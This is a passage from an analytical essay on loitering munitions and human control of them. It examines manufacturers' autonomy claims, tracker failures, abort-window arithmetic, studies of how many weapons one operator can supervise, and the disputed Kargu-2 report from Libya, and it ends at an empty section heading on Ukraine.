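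The original Warmate can be read the same way. WB Group's *WARMATE* (2017) advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode", but it works on a "selected target" and relies on video tracking. Watts and Bode record that the company elsewhere calls the Warmate "semi-autonomous during a strike" and insists that the operator has full control and bears full responsibility. These statements are compatible if "attack" in the brochure means only the dive.

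Horowitz's remark fits the newer Warmate 5 less well. WB Group's *WARMATE 5 Loitering Munition* says the munition can "identify and engage targets independently". Taken literally, it chooses what to hit, which is a targeting function and not a flight correction. The wording may be loose sales language, and an operator may still have to approve each attack. But a buyer or diplomat who had learned to discount the phrase "fully autonomous" when applied to the older Warmate could easily discount this claim too, and miss a real change.

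AeroVironment has used "autonomous" even more broadly. AeroVironment's *Switchblade®* (2017) says the munition "can be operated manually or autonomously". Gitlin explained the autonomous option as flying through waypoints that the operator enters before launch. In Breaking Defense (2024), Nawabi describes the company's goal as "end-to-end complete mission autonomy" for weapons that work in swarms and need no operator in the loop. The company's page on the Switchblade 600 Block 2 calls its recognition software "automatic" in one paragraph and "aided" in another. "Aided" suggests that the software helps a person decide, but "automatic" does not make clear whether a person has to make the decision.

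The term "human in the loop" can be used just as loosely. DefenseMirror's *Elbit Systems Unveils FAST Capability Integrating UAS and Loitering Munition* repeats a claim that the SkyStriker keeps a "man in the loop" even where an opponent denies communications. This could mean that its datalink survives some jamming. But if the link is lost completely, the operator's only part in the attack is what they decided before losing it.

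A specific verb is usually more informative than the word "autonomous". The SkyStriker, for example, flies to its area and follows a marked target by itself, but a person selects the target. In Popular Science, Atherton similarly calls the Switchblade a weapon with autonomous features, not an autonomous weapon in the strictest sense. He quotes the drone scholar Arthur Holland Michel, who would rather set definitions aside and ask whether operators know enough about the situation to decide on using force.

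### How a tracker loses its target

Atherton's Brookings article points out that errors can arise at every step between the sensor and the explosion. A camera can work poorly in unusual weather, an algorithm can mistake a person for a tree or a tree for a person, and a program can misjudge its distance from the target. If an operator marks the target, the software does not have to label it, which removes one source of error, but the software still has to track the right object until impact.

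When a vehicle drives behind trees or under a bridge, the tracker has nothing to match. It typically assumes that the vehicle has kept moving as before and searches where it should reappear. This fails if the driver stops under the bridge. An operator watching the video will immediately see that the vehicle has disappeared. It is harder to tell whether a vehicle that comes out on the other side is the same one, and the operator may have only a second or two to decide.

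Two similar lorries passing each other are more dangerous, because the best match in the next image may be the wrong lorry. If the marker switches lorries, the screen still looks normal afterwards because the marker is on a lorry of the right kind. The crossing might take a second, and only an operator who watched it closely could notice the switch. An investigator could find it after the strike by going through the recording image by image.

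Fog, dust and smoke make a target harder for both the tracker and the operator to see. A vehicle about as warm as the ground around it is also hard to pick out. If the picture is poor before the attack, the operator may have minutes to notice and wait for a better one. If dust blows across during the dive, the operator has only seconds. A tracker on board works with images straight from the camera, while the operator receives them over a radio link. When the video breaks up, the operator may not know whether the tracker has also lost the target or is still following it.

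A track can also drift. Each time the software updates the target's stored appearance, it may include a little of the background, such as a shadow or the edge of a wall, and after many updates it may be following the wall. Drift can take several seconds, so an operator has longer to notice it than a sudden switch, but there is no single moment when the track obviously goes wrong. From far away, the target and the wall may be only a few pixels apart, and by the time the gap is easy to see, it may be too late to abort. The munition would probably miss without hitting anything else in an open field, but on a street it could hit the house next door.

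The software can detect some of these failures by measuring how well each new image matches the stored one. A low score would reveal that the target had gone out of sight or that dust filled the image. The score would not reliably reveal that the software was tracking the wrong lorry, which might match very well, or that it was slowly drifting off target as the stored image changed along with the error. Designers also have to decide whether a munition with a low score should warn the operator, continue on its last estimate or break off the attack. Their choice can determine what happens in the final seconds, when the operator no longer has time to decide.

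Accuracy figures don't capture these problems well. WB Group gives the Warmate a circular error probable of 1.5 metres, which means that half of its hits should fall within 1.5 metres of the aim point. This doesn't measure how far off the other half are. A munition that switched to the wrong lorry and hit the middle of it would still count as accurate.

### The abort window

IsraelDefense reported in 2017 that a SkyStriker operator can abort up to two seconds before impact. Janes later gave the same limit, so the figure probably comes from Elbit, the manufacturer, and not from a separate test. AeroVironment is less exact about the Switchblade. ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020) says the operator can abort "at any time", while Defense Advancement says "within seconds of impact". "At any time" cannot be literally true, because any aircraft needs time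 and distance to turn away.

UAS Vision gives the SkyStriker a top speed of 100 knots (about 51 metres a second) and a diving speed of up to 300 knots (about 154 metres a second). If it dives at 100 metres a second, roughly the middle of that range, the last possible abort, two seconds before impact, comes 200 metres from the target.

The operator also needs time to react, and the video and the command both take time to transmit. If the two transmissions take half a second together, and a person needs one second to notice a problem, decide and press the button, that would seem to leave half a second of the two seconds, or 50 metres of flight, in which to understand what is happening. The transmission and reaction times are illustrative assumptions, not figures from Elbit.

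Even this is too generous. The two seconds are a deadline, and nothing that the operator does after it can stop the attack. The delays therefore have to fit in before the deadline:

2 seconds + 0.5 seconds of link delay + 1 second of reaction = 3.5 seconds before impact

At 100 metres a second, the munition is then 350 metres away. After that point, the operator cannot stop the strike, whatever happens. If Elbit measures its limit from the press of the button, that limit already includes the command's travel time, and the total is slightly shorter.

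The same calculation for other speeds gives the following distances. Only the SkyStriker has a published two-second limit, so the rows for the Warmate and Switchblade assume the same limit at their advertised attack or sprint speeds.

| Munition and speed | Distance 2 seconds before impact | Distance 3.5 seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Warmate, 150 km/h | 83 metres | 146 metres |
| Switchblade 600, 185 km/h | 103 metres | 180 metres |
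| SkyStriker, assumed 100 metres a second | 200 metres | 350 metres |
| SkyStriker, 300 knots | 309 metres | 540 metres |

The faster a loitering munition dives, the farther it is from the target at the last moment when the operator can still abort, and the smaller the target looks on the screen. Elbit Systems' *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile* promotes diving speeds above 300 knots because they make the SkyStriker hard to detect and intercept. With a fixed zoom, an object looks twice as large each time the distance halves, so the clearest pictures of the target and the people near it arrive in the last two seconds, when it is too late to abort.

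In 3.5 seconds, someone walking covers about 5 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 50. A car could therefore be well clear of the target at the operator's last chance to react and next to it at impact.

If a dive lasts 15 seconds, the operator has 11.5 seconds before that point to notice a problem. An attentive operator could see a bus pull up, or see that the marker is on the wrong vehicle, and abort. It would be much harder to work out whether the men around a lorry are soldiers or mechanics, and there would rarely be time to ask a commander. The operator has to settle such questions while the munition is still circling.

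The one-second reaction time is also fairly optimistic. It suits an operator who expects a particular problem, such as traffic on a nearby road, and has a finger ready on the control. A tired operator, or one looking at another screen, could take several seconds longer. If the operator took four seconds to react, the last useful warning would come 6.5 seconds before impact, or 650 metres away at the assumed speed.

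### More controllable than a shell?

The makers argue that aborting lets the operator reverse a decision to attack, which artillery crews cannot do once they have fired. In AeroVironment's example, the operator sees non-combatants near the target, breaks off the attack and later strikes the same target or a different one. In Elbit's example, civilians suddenly appear and the operator sends the SkyStriker back to loitering until conditions are right. Elbit calls this ability rare, although most of the munitions in Watts and Bode's catalogue reportedly have it.

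The arithmetic supports the makers up to a point. If a shell takes 30 seconds to reach its target, the gunners can do nothing about a family that walks into the area during that time. With the SkyStriker figures above, the period in which nobody can respond shrinks to 3.5 seconds, or 6.5 seconds with the slow operator. Either would be a large improvement.

Being able to attack again or recover the munition should also make operators more willing to abort. If an abort wasted the munition, an operator under fire would have a strong reason to let a doubtful attack continue. Aborting a SkyStriker attack uses some time and battery power, and the target may escape, but the munition can attack again, and the crew can recover it by parachute if it goes unused. The makers' brochures include no figures on how often operators abort.

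Gitlin goes too far when he tells The War Zone that non-combatants near a Switchblade's target "won't be harmed". A tracker follows the target regardless of who is nearby. Their safety depends on the size of the blast, the angle of attack and whether the operator sees them early enough. Atherton writes in Popular Science that calling off an attack requires someone able and willing to watch the video until it ends. He gives the example of a supposed tank that turns out, as the camera gets closer, to be a school bus. By the calculation above, if a SkyStriker were diving at 100 metres a second, the bus would have to be recognisable on the video from at least 350 metres away.

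## The retargetable missile experiments: how many munitions one operator can supervise

Automatic flight saves operators time, and armies may want to use that time to have each operator supervise several munitions. But the operator may be watching a different munition's video when the school bus comes into view. Whether one person can safely supervise several munitions depends on whether automatic flight reduces the work or mainly changes it. Some of the most relevant experiments involved a cruise missile.

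### Redirecting missiles in flight

The US Navy's Tomahawk missile can hit a target about 1,000 miles away, but crews could not change the course of earlier versions after launch. The Navy wanted operators to be able to redirect a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk. Cummings and Guerlain explain in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* that the Navy also wanted the missile to circle until an operator sent it to a newly discovered target, such as an air-defence launcher that had just begun transmitting. A Harop does much the same job. A single strike could include 128 Tomahawks for operators to manage.

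Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, describes a simulation of this work with 42 Navy participants. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, and the other showed which missiles could still reach which targets, next to a chat window. Participants' main task was to redirect missiles when new targets appeared, but they also received questions by chat, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. Cummings measured workload by how long they took to answer, because busy people answer later. She used the correctness of their answers to measure situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next.

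Participants controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Workload rose with the number of missiles, and performance fell significantly on three objective measures at 16. A later analysis found that situation awareness also fell at 16, but that result is less certain because Cummings's 2004 account reports no significant difference in awareness between workload levels. Cummings suspected that the questions were not sensitive enough, or that the chat had made some people lose track of the situation.

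The limit of sixteen missiles is also uncertain. Jones and Guerlain tested 42 students with the same three numbers of missiles (*Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, 2004). They confirmed that the table matching missiles to targets was useful, but could not confirm the earlier estimates of how many missiles a person can handle. The limit may depend heavily on the operator and the screen design.

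The figure also does not apply directly to loitering munitions. Cummings's participants worked from a map and a table, while the operator of a camera-guided munition has to study video and decide what it shows. That probably takes more attention per weapon, so one operator can likely supervise fewer of them.

Cummings told participants repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and that answering questions in the chat window was the least important task. Unexpectedly, many still answered every question before dealing with an urgent new target. People who kept chatting more than ten seconds after an alert had lower overall scores, although the correlation was moderate (−0.29) and Cummings had not planned this analysis. The result matters for the argument that automation frees the operator to concentrate on the target, because these operators had no missiles to steer and many gave their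 attention to the chat instead.

### The fan-out estimate

Engineers have a simple formula for the number of vehicles one person can handle, called the fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, take it from earlier work on ground robots:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. Suppose a munition can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. The fan-out is (60 + 10) ÷ 10, or seven. After attending to one munition, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time for six others.

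Automatic flight lets one operator supervise more munitions because it lengthens the neglect time, which is how long each one can fly without the operator's attention. A hand-flown drone has almost no neglect time, so a pilot can fly only one at a time. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which people controlled up to 12 uncrewed aircraft, depending on the amount of automation.

The operator in this example could handle at most seven munitions under perfect conditions. Each munition needs 10 seconds in every 70, so seven would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell report that performance degrades significantly once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Five munitions would take up 50 of every 70 seconds, or 71 per cent, so four would be safer.

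The formula also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If a munition only has to stay on course and attack on time, one that picks its own targets could have a very long neglect time, and therefore a very high fan-out, because the operator would be deciding almost nothing. For human control, acceptable performance would have to include a person's judgement of each target, and the time that judgement takes would count as interaction time.

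### Three targets at once

An operator with a modest average workload can still face dangerous delays when several targets appear at once. Suppose that three munitions find possible targets at the same moment, and that the operator judges them in turn, taking 15 seconds over each. All three decisions take 45 seconds, which is only 7.5 per cent of a ten-minute period in which nothing else happens. But the third target waits 30 seconds before the operator looks at it, and in that time a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres.

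The delay grows if the operator also watches each dive, ready to abort it. The table assumes that a dive lasts 15 seconds and that the operator finishes with one munition before turning to the next.

| Targets found at once | Last decision ends, if the operator only judges targets | Last attack ends, if the operator also watches every dive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 1 minute 30 seconds |
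| 10 | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 5 minutes |

An operator can shorten the queue by judging targets faster, leaving a munition's dive unwatched, or letting some targets go. Letting targets go is the only option that doesn't weaken control over the attacks that go ahead, but it may be the hardest to choose under fire.

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

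If each munition in the earlier example waits an average of 20 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from seven to 60 ÷ 30 + 1, or three. The 20 seconds is invented, but the fall is within the range Cummings and Mitchell found when they measured waiting in an experiment.

### Problems that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 participants each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew planned routes, and the participants rerouted them when threats or targets changed. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13. Each of four groups got a different amount of computer help. At the lowest level, the computer showed the schedule as a table. At the highest, which put the human on the loop, the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

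Most of the waiting came from problems that the operator had not noticed, which accounted for an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Sometimes a drone flew into a danger area and nobody redirected it, or the operator forgot to fire and left the drone circling over its target. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more informative than the seconds.

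When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, estimated capacity in the harder session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of computer help. The smallest fall was in the group whose drones fired automatically. Its members had the least to do but still failed to notice when a plan had gone wrong.

More help did not always improve performance. One group had software that predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its members became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and problems piled up late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that this group was not effectively controlling even its four drones. They acknowledge that, with only three people in each group, the percentages could easily change in a larger experiment. Still, like the Navy participants who kept answering chat messages, these people concentrated on one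 part of the job and neglected a more important one.

Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness drops when operators are bored or complacent, as well as when they are overloaded. An operator who watches munitions circle for hours may therefore be slow to react to the one event that requires a decision. A 30-minute session is too short to show how serious this problem becomes over a nine-hour Harop flight.

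### When the computer suggests an answer

Software could shorten the queue by recommending what to do, but operators may then accept bad recommendations because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when other information contradicts it.

Cummings and Guerlain had 64 students choose which Tomahawk to redirect to a new target. The students had about an hour and a half of training and then worked from printed tables. In one trial, the table listed only the missiles that could reach the target. In the other, it also had symbols ranking the computer's top three choices. For half the students, the computer's first choice was wrong, because they had received intelligence that its algorithm could not take into account.

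Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but their accuracy across all the trials did not differ significantly. Students given a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those given a correct one. They also took no longer to decide, as they might have if the wrong recommendation had made them stop and think.

The result is suggestive, but some of the extra mistakes may have another cause, since a problem with conflicting intelligence could be harder with or without a computer's advice. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. They also describe a more useful comparison from Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse.

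Cummings and Guerlain responded by automating only part of the Tomahawk decision. In the next prototype, the computer would work out which missiles had enough fuel and the right warhead, since checking up to 128 missiles by hand would overwhelm anyone. It would not recommend which to use. The same division would suit loitering munitions. Software can safely show an operator which munitions have enough battery to reach a vehicle. Having it label the vehicle as a tank on the video is riskier, because the operator is there to make that judgment and, with other targets waiting, has a strong reason to accept the label and move on.

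### Can one person control ten Warmates?

The claim that one operator can control ten Warmates comes from WB Group's plan for a swarm of loitering munitions and reconnaissance drones, which the company presented at a Polish arms fair in September 2021. Shephard Media's *Polish anti-A2AD system blends ISR and strike capabilities* reports that tests showed a single operator could effectively control up to ten at once in coordinated attacks. The article does not report how many operators took part, what they had to do or how many mistakes they made.

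Other accounts give no figure. The American website of WB Group says only that one operator "may be able to control several" Warmates, and Army Recognition's *Poland WB Group Demonstrates New Drone-Linked Armored Platoon to NATO Delegation* (2025) says that single operators can manage "multiple" munitions. Ten is also the number of munitions in a standard set. Army Recognition's *Poland Orders Warmate 3 Strike Drones to Prepare for High-Intensity Conflicts* (2025) describes each set in a Polish order as one command element and ten munitions. That may explain the number's appeal, but it doesn't show that one operator can control ten at once, because an army could fly them one after another.

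How many munitions one operator can supervise depends largely on what "control" means. WB Group's brochure *Dismounted Observation & Command System U-GATE* (2020) describes the headset terminal that soldiers use to direct Warmates. The operator sees the available munitions on a map and connects to one to receive its video, while the terminal shows the position and flight mode of the others. The operator can then steer the selected munition by hand, send it to a place on the map where it will circle, or mark a target on a still image for it to fly into.

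In that sense, ten munitions per operator is believable. If each munition needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out formula gives ten as long as each can be left alone for 135 seconds. The operator would stay below 70 per cent busy if each needed attention no more than about once every three and a half minutes. A Warmate, which can circle for up to 70 minutes, could easily meet that condition, and the operator could attack with the ten one after another.

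A coordinated attack is much harder to supervise. WB Group advertises mass attacks that overwhelm an opponent's defences, which work best if the munitions arrive close together. If ten Warmates dive at ten separate targets at once and each dive takes 15 seconds, the operator has an average of 1.5 seconds to watch each one. Reacting to a problem could take one second of that. The operator could judge every target beforehand, but that would take two and a half minutes by the table above. The first judgement and the still image used for marking would then be more than two minutes old when the dives began.

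The claim is more convincing when all ten munitions attack one target, such as an isolated radar site. The operator then has only one judgement to make, and one video may be enough to notice a reason to abort. The operator would still have to abort all ten in time, and WB Group does not explain in its published descriptions whether one command can do that.

WB Group could also reach ten munitions per operator by leaving more to the software. Military Technology (2021) reports that the swarm can engage targets autonomously, from take-off to strike. If the tests relied on this, they showed how many munitions one person can launch rather than supervise, and that number could be far higher than ten. Bode and Watts warn that control over specific targeting decisions may become "more nominal than meaningful". One person responsible for ten simultaneous dives would be a clear example, even if they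 had approved each one.

### Less work or harder work?

The experiments give some support to a criticism, which Bode and Watts take from Bradshaw and co-authors, that automation leaves the operator with less work but makes that work harder. Cummings and Mitchell's most automated group had fewer actions to perform, but they had to notice when the automation was following an outdated plan. The students who were given a wrong recommendation had to realise that the computer lacked a piece of intelligence. A person who has not been doing the routine work may also find it harder to take over.

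There is also a good case for automation. The participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment learned to supervise four simulated drones after one and a half to two hours of training, which would be very little time to learn to fly even one attack drone by hand. WB Group even says that its terminal needs "no training". That may be nearly true of pressing the buttons, but it is a poor guide to how long someone needs to learn to tell a military lorry from a civilian one, or to recognise when a tracker is failing. Units that have switched from hand-flown drones, as some in Ukraine have, would provide better evidence. Bode and Watts want governments to publish the level and character of the training operators receive, which would help settle how much they need.

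Automation should also reduce the fatigue of constant steering, although none of these experiments measured it. In *New Contracts for WARMATE Loitering Munition*, WB Group makes much the same case for waiting over an area as IAI does for the Harop, and promises "increased decision time". This is convincing for one operator with one munition, because nothing else competes for the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell's results also offer some support with several drones, since operators in the two groups with the most computer help spent less time solving each problem.

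The two sides are partly talking about different numbers of munitions. The case for automation is strongest when one person supervises one munition, while the evidence of overload comes from people who supervised at least four. An army that gives each operator ten munitions uses up the time that automation saved, and possibly more when several targets appear together. A limit on how many munitions one person may have in the air would address this only indirectly, since nine Warmates circling over an empty field need little attention. A limit on how many separate targets one person may attack at once would be more useful. That limit is probably one if the operator has to watch each dive closely enough to abort it.

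## Kargu-2 in Libya: a disputed report of attacks without an operator

In March 2021, United Nations investigators appeared to describe munitions attacking in Libya without anyone watching. They named the Kargu-2, a four-rotor loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. It weighs about 7 kilograms, flies for up to 30 minutes and carries a camera and a warhead for use against people or armour. Many news outlets took the investigators to mean that a "killer robot" had attacked people for the first time. STM denied this, and the public evidence is still inconclusive.

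### What the Panel wrote

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the Security Council's arms embargo, devoted much of its 548-page report to ships, cargo flights and the states behind them. One paragraph concerns an offensive against forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The Government of National Accord (GNA), which the UN recognised and Turkey armed, announced the offensive on 27 March 2020. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

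Because of the word "or", any particular convoy may have been attacked by a Bayraktar TB2, a larger drone that a crew flies remotely. The Panel did not give a place, time or target for any Kargu-2 strike. It described how the munitions were programmed, which leaves open whether an operator was connected during an attack, since a munition that can work without a datalink may still have one.

The date is also uncertain. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) dates the attack to 27 March 2020, but that is the day the GNA announced its offensive. The Panel wrote only that the attacks came "subsequently", and Haftar's forces did not withdraw from around Tripoli until early June. According to its list of embargo breaches, the Panel identified the Kargu-2 on 27 May.

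The Panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The phrase "significant casualties" in its next paragraph refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The Verge mistakenly applied the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The Panel cited no source for the sentence about programming, but a footnote to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The Panel may have based the sentence on an account from someone who had seen the munitions prepared for launch, or on STM's advertising. Turkey could have clarified this, but it did not give detailed answers to the Panel's questions about arms deliveries.

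The Panel had little reason to investigate further, because delivering a munition breaches an embargo whatever mode its users select. World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* points out that the Panel mentioned the Kargu-2 to criticise Turkey for sending weapons at all.

The same list of weapons supplied to the GNA's forces includes an IAI Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020. "Fire, forget and find" describes a Harpy well, so the Panel may have had more than one weapon in mind when it wrote about autonomous systems in the plural. But a Harpy could not have hunted supply lorries, which do not transmit radar signals.

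### How STM changed its description

Before the Panel's report, STM advertised autonomy as an advantage. Its 2018 text, reposted in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), offered "autonomous and manual modes" and listed vehicles and people as possible targets. In a promotional video from the same year, which Bode and Watts describe, STM said the munition could "autonomously fire-and-forget" after the operator entered the target's coordinates. The video also showed the software detecting a stationary pick-up truck, which the munition then hit. The product description in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), published in November 2020, four months before the Panel's report, still listed both modes.

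The report became international news in late May 2021. In June, STM's chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". STM said in a July press release that the munition's autonomy was limited to navigation. Its brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, which uses the new wording, describes navigation as fully autonomous and the strike as "fully performed by the operator".

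Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language without changing the weapon. The timing supports them, since a few weeks is very little time to redesign a munition already in service. The new wording doesn't show whether STM was correcting an exaggeration or had stopped advertising a real ability that had become embarrassing.

The new wording is not consistent either. Güleryüz also said that the company's software distinguishes between people, animals and vehicles, which is a targeting function. The brochure lists an "Automatic Target Recognition System" for the Kargu and a compatible radio seeker with "automatic target selection". It also advertises KERKES, software that lets drones carry out missions without satellite signals or radio contact. KERKES comes close to what the Panel described, but STM presents it mainly as a navigation aid, and there is no public evidence that the munitions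 in Libya had it.

STM has since added more automation to the Kargu but still says that a person controls each strike. According to a newer STM brochure, *KARGU*, the radio seeker finds transmitters by itself, but the attack takes place "under man-in-the-loop control". The company's product page, also titled *KARGU*, describes swarms that recognise objects and prioritise targets. STM (2025) released footage of six Kargus flying themselves in formation before attacking designated targets. None of this is evidence about 2020, when the munition may have had fewer abilities.

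### Three kinds of attack without a datalink

The Panel's sentence about data connectivity could describe any of three attacks, and a person decides something different in each.

| Kind of attack | What a person decides | When the munition can do without the datalink |
|---|---|---|
| Flight to coordinates | The exact place to hit | From launch |
| Homing on an operator-designated target | The particular object to hit | After the operator marks the object |
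| Search for a target profile | The area and the kind of object | From launch |

The munition would be an autonomous weapon system, as the term is commonly used, only if it searched for a target profile. Much of the press understood the Panel to be describing such a search. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, although it added "if confirmed" when explaining the significance of the attack. Four years later, The Signal presented the story as fact. An NPR story carried by WRVO (2021) was more careful, noting that the Panel did not explicitly report any deaths from the weapon.

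Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare whose 2021 article helped start the coverage, told The Verge that the Panel's report "heavily implies" that the munitions used machine learning to attack. He had good reasons to think so: the Panel called the weapons autonomous, used the word "find", and named a munition whose maker advertised that it could recognize vehicles and people. But his claims were more cautious than many of the headlines. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he said that the munition was capable of attacking people autonomously, but that he did not know whether it had done so.

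STM's account implies that an operator chose each target and the munition then homed on it. This would suit an attack on moving lorries, but the operator would need a datalink until they marked the target, so "programmed" would be an odd word for it. The coordinates in STM's 2018 video suggest another ordinary explanation, that a crew could have sent a Kargu-2 to a parked vehicle or a known position without any link. This would work badly against a moving convoy. Under either explanation, the Panel must have used "find" loosely. That is quite possible, because it was writing about the course of the war and used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" without defining it.

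The UN Institute for Disarmament Research took a position in between. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* says the munitions could probably pick out moving objects on video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities or apply the law of war. The article also counts programming the mission as a form of human control. This is correct but incomplete. A planner chose where to send the munition and what it should look for, but if the munition then searched for a match, nobody chose the particular person or lorry that it hit. A weapon can also be autonomous without understanding the law of war, as the Harpy is.

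Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but told The Verge that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it difficult to attribute any death to one weapon. Bode and Watts likewise consider it unclear which mode the GNA's forces used.

McDonald's position is the best supported. The Panel's wording fits a search for a target profile better than it fits the other two kinds of attack, but it is weak evidence because it is a single unsourced sentence about something the Panel had no particular need to check. STM's denial is also weak evidence, because the company had a reputation to protect and had previously advertised much of what it denied.

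Some experts thought that even a confirmed autonomous attack would not have been news, since the Harpy has been able to attack without an operator for decades. Kallenborn replied that a child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar, while software that recognises people by camera could mistake the child for a soldier.

### Why the mode is hard to see from outside

Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The same camera can supply images to an operator or to software that looks for lorries, and the same tracker can follow a vehicle picked by either. The difference is whether the program waits for a person's command before the dive, and on some weapons this may be no more than a setting.

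A film of the attack might therefore show the munition circle, turn and dive, but not whether someone ten kilometres away gave a command. Video from the munition's camera would be more useful if it included the operator's display, but a box around a vehicle could have been drawn by either the operator or the software.

Wreckage can sometimes show whether a drone attacked without an operator. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly attacked on its own, while the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that it could not have. The first test cannot settle the matter for the Kargu-2, which has a radio link to its ground station whether or not anyone uses it. The second could only provide evidence against autonomy, because an AI chip might instead run software that tracks a target chosen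 by an operator. Investigators might also recover flight logs or images from a munition that crashed without exploding, unless encryption or a self-destruct function prevented it. A munition that exploded as intended would probably have destroyed most of this evidence.

The distance from launch site to strike could also indicate whether the crew was still in contact with the munition. STM lists a radio range of 10 kilometres for the Kargu with an external antenna, but at its cruising speed of 72 kilometres per hour it could fly about 36 kilometres in half an hour. A strike 25 kilometres from the launch site would suggest that the crew had lost contact, although a second ground station or a relay could have extended the link. The Panel published no launch sites or strike locations that would allow this check.

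Kallenborn also suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or more drones than the available operators could control. Orders and intercepted conversations could also help. The Panel found that Haftar's side in Libya had received an anti-drone gun, and that Russian mercenaries supporting it had expertise in electronic countermeasures. The GNA's forces therefore had a reason to want munitions that could work without a datalink, but this does not show that they used them without one.

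### Which records would settle the case

For a Kargu-2 strike, the most useful evidence would be the mission plan loaded before launch, the ground station's log of commands, and the video the operator saw. A command to mark a lorry, followed by a dive on the same lorry, would show that a person chose the target. If the log instead contained a software detection and then a dive, with no command between them, that would show that the munition's software selected the target. Investigators would also need to know which software version was installed and to match the log to the time and place of the strike.

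Armed forces routinely record attacks by remotely controlled weapons, so Turkey or the former GNA forces may still have recordings from Libya, but these would be hard to trust. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes a way to make records of future attacks trustworthy, as part of a treaty that would require an accountable person to control each attack. The ground station would record the operator's video, commands and hands on the controls, along with the identities of the operator and the commander. A computer would turn the record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. An international organisation would collect the codes soon after the attack and could request the full records months later. If a record still produced the same code, nobody had altered it since the code was made.

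Altmann, a physicist, prefers this to inspecting weapons in advance, because armies would resist showing their software and could load a different version once the inspectors left. A loitering munition destroys its own copy of the record when it attacks, so he would have it send its data to the ground station first. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work. If jamming cut the link, the munition could not send its data. The station would still have a record of any target the operator had marked, but no proof that the munition hit that target.

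Later research has improved the methods for investigating such a case but has not established what happened in this one. In 2024 Altmann wrote only that early autonomous models "may have been used" in Libya. When Kallenborn returned to the case a year later, he still relied on the 2021 report and called its account an allegation. He also wrote that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, Ismail Demir, had denied that the Kargu-2 was used in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could have the technology.

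The Panel still monitors the embargo and found Turkey in breach again in the period from October 2024 to February 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). The Panel can establish a breach by tracing deliveries, but to establish what the Kargu-2s did in 2020 it would need records from the people who launched them. Even if Turkey released a recording now, there would be no code from 2020 to check it against.

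## Ukraine: drones that finish the attack after the signal is lost

Nobody has established whether a Kargu-2 attacked without a datalink in Libya, but drones in Ukraine increasingly finish their attacks without one. In most cases the operator still picks the target by marking an object on the video, and the drone homes on it even if the radio link then fails. Many of these drones are FPVs, which a pilot flies by hand until the target is marked. An FPV normally flies straight out to attack and does not wait over an area, so it is not strictly a loitering munition. But it homes in the same way as a Switchblade or a Warmate, and its operator faces the same decisions.

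### Why the link fails close to the target

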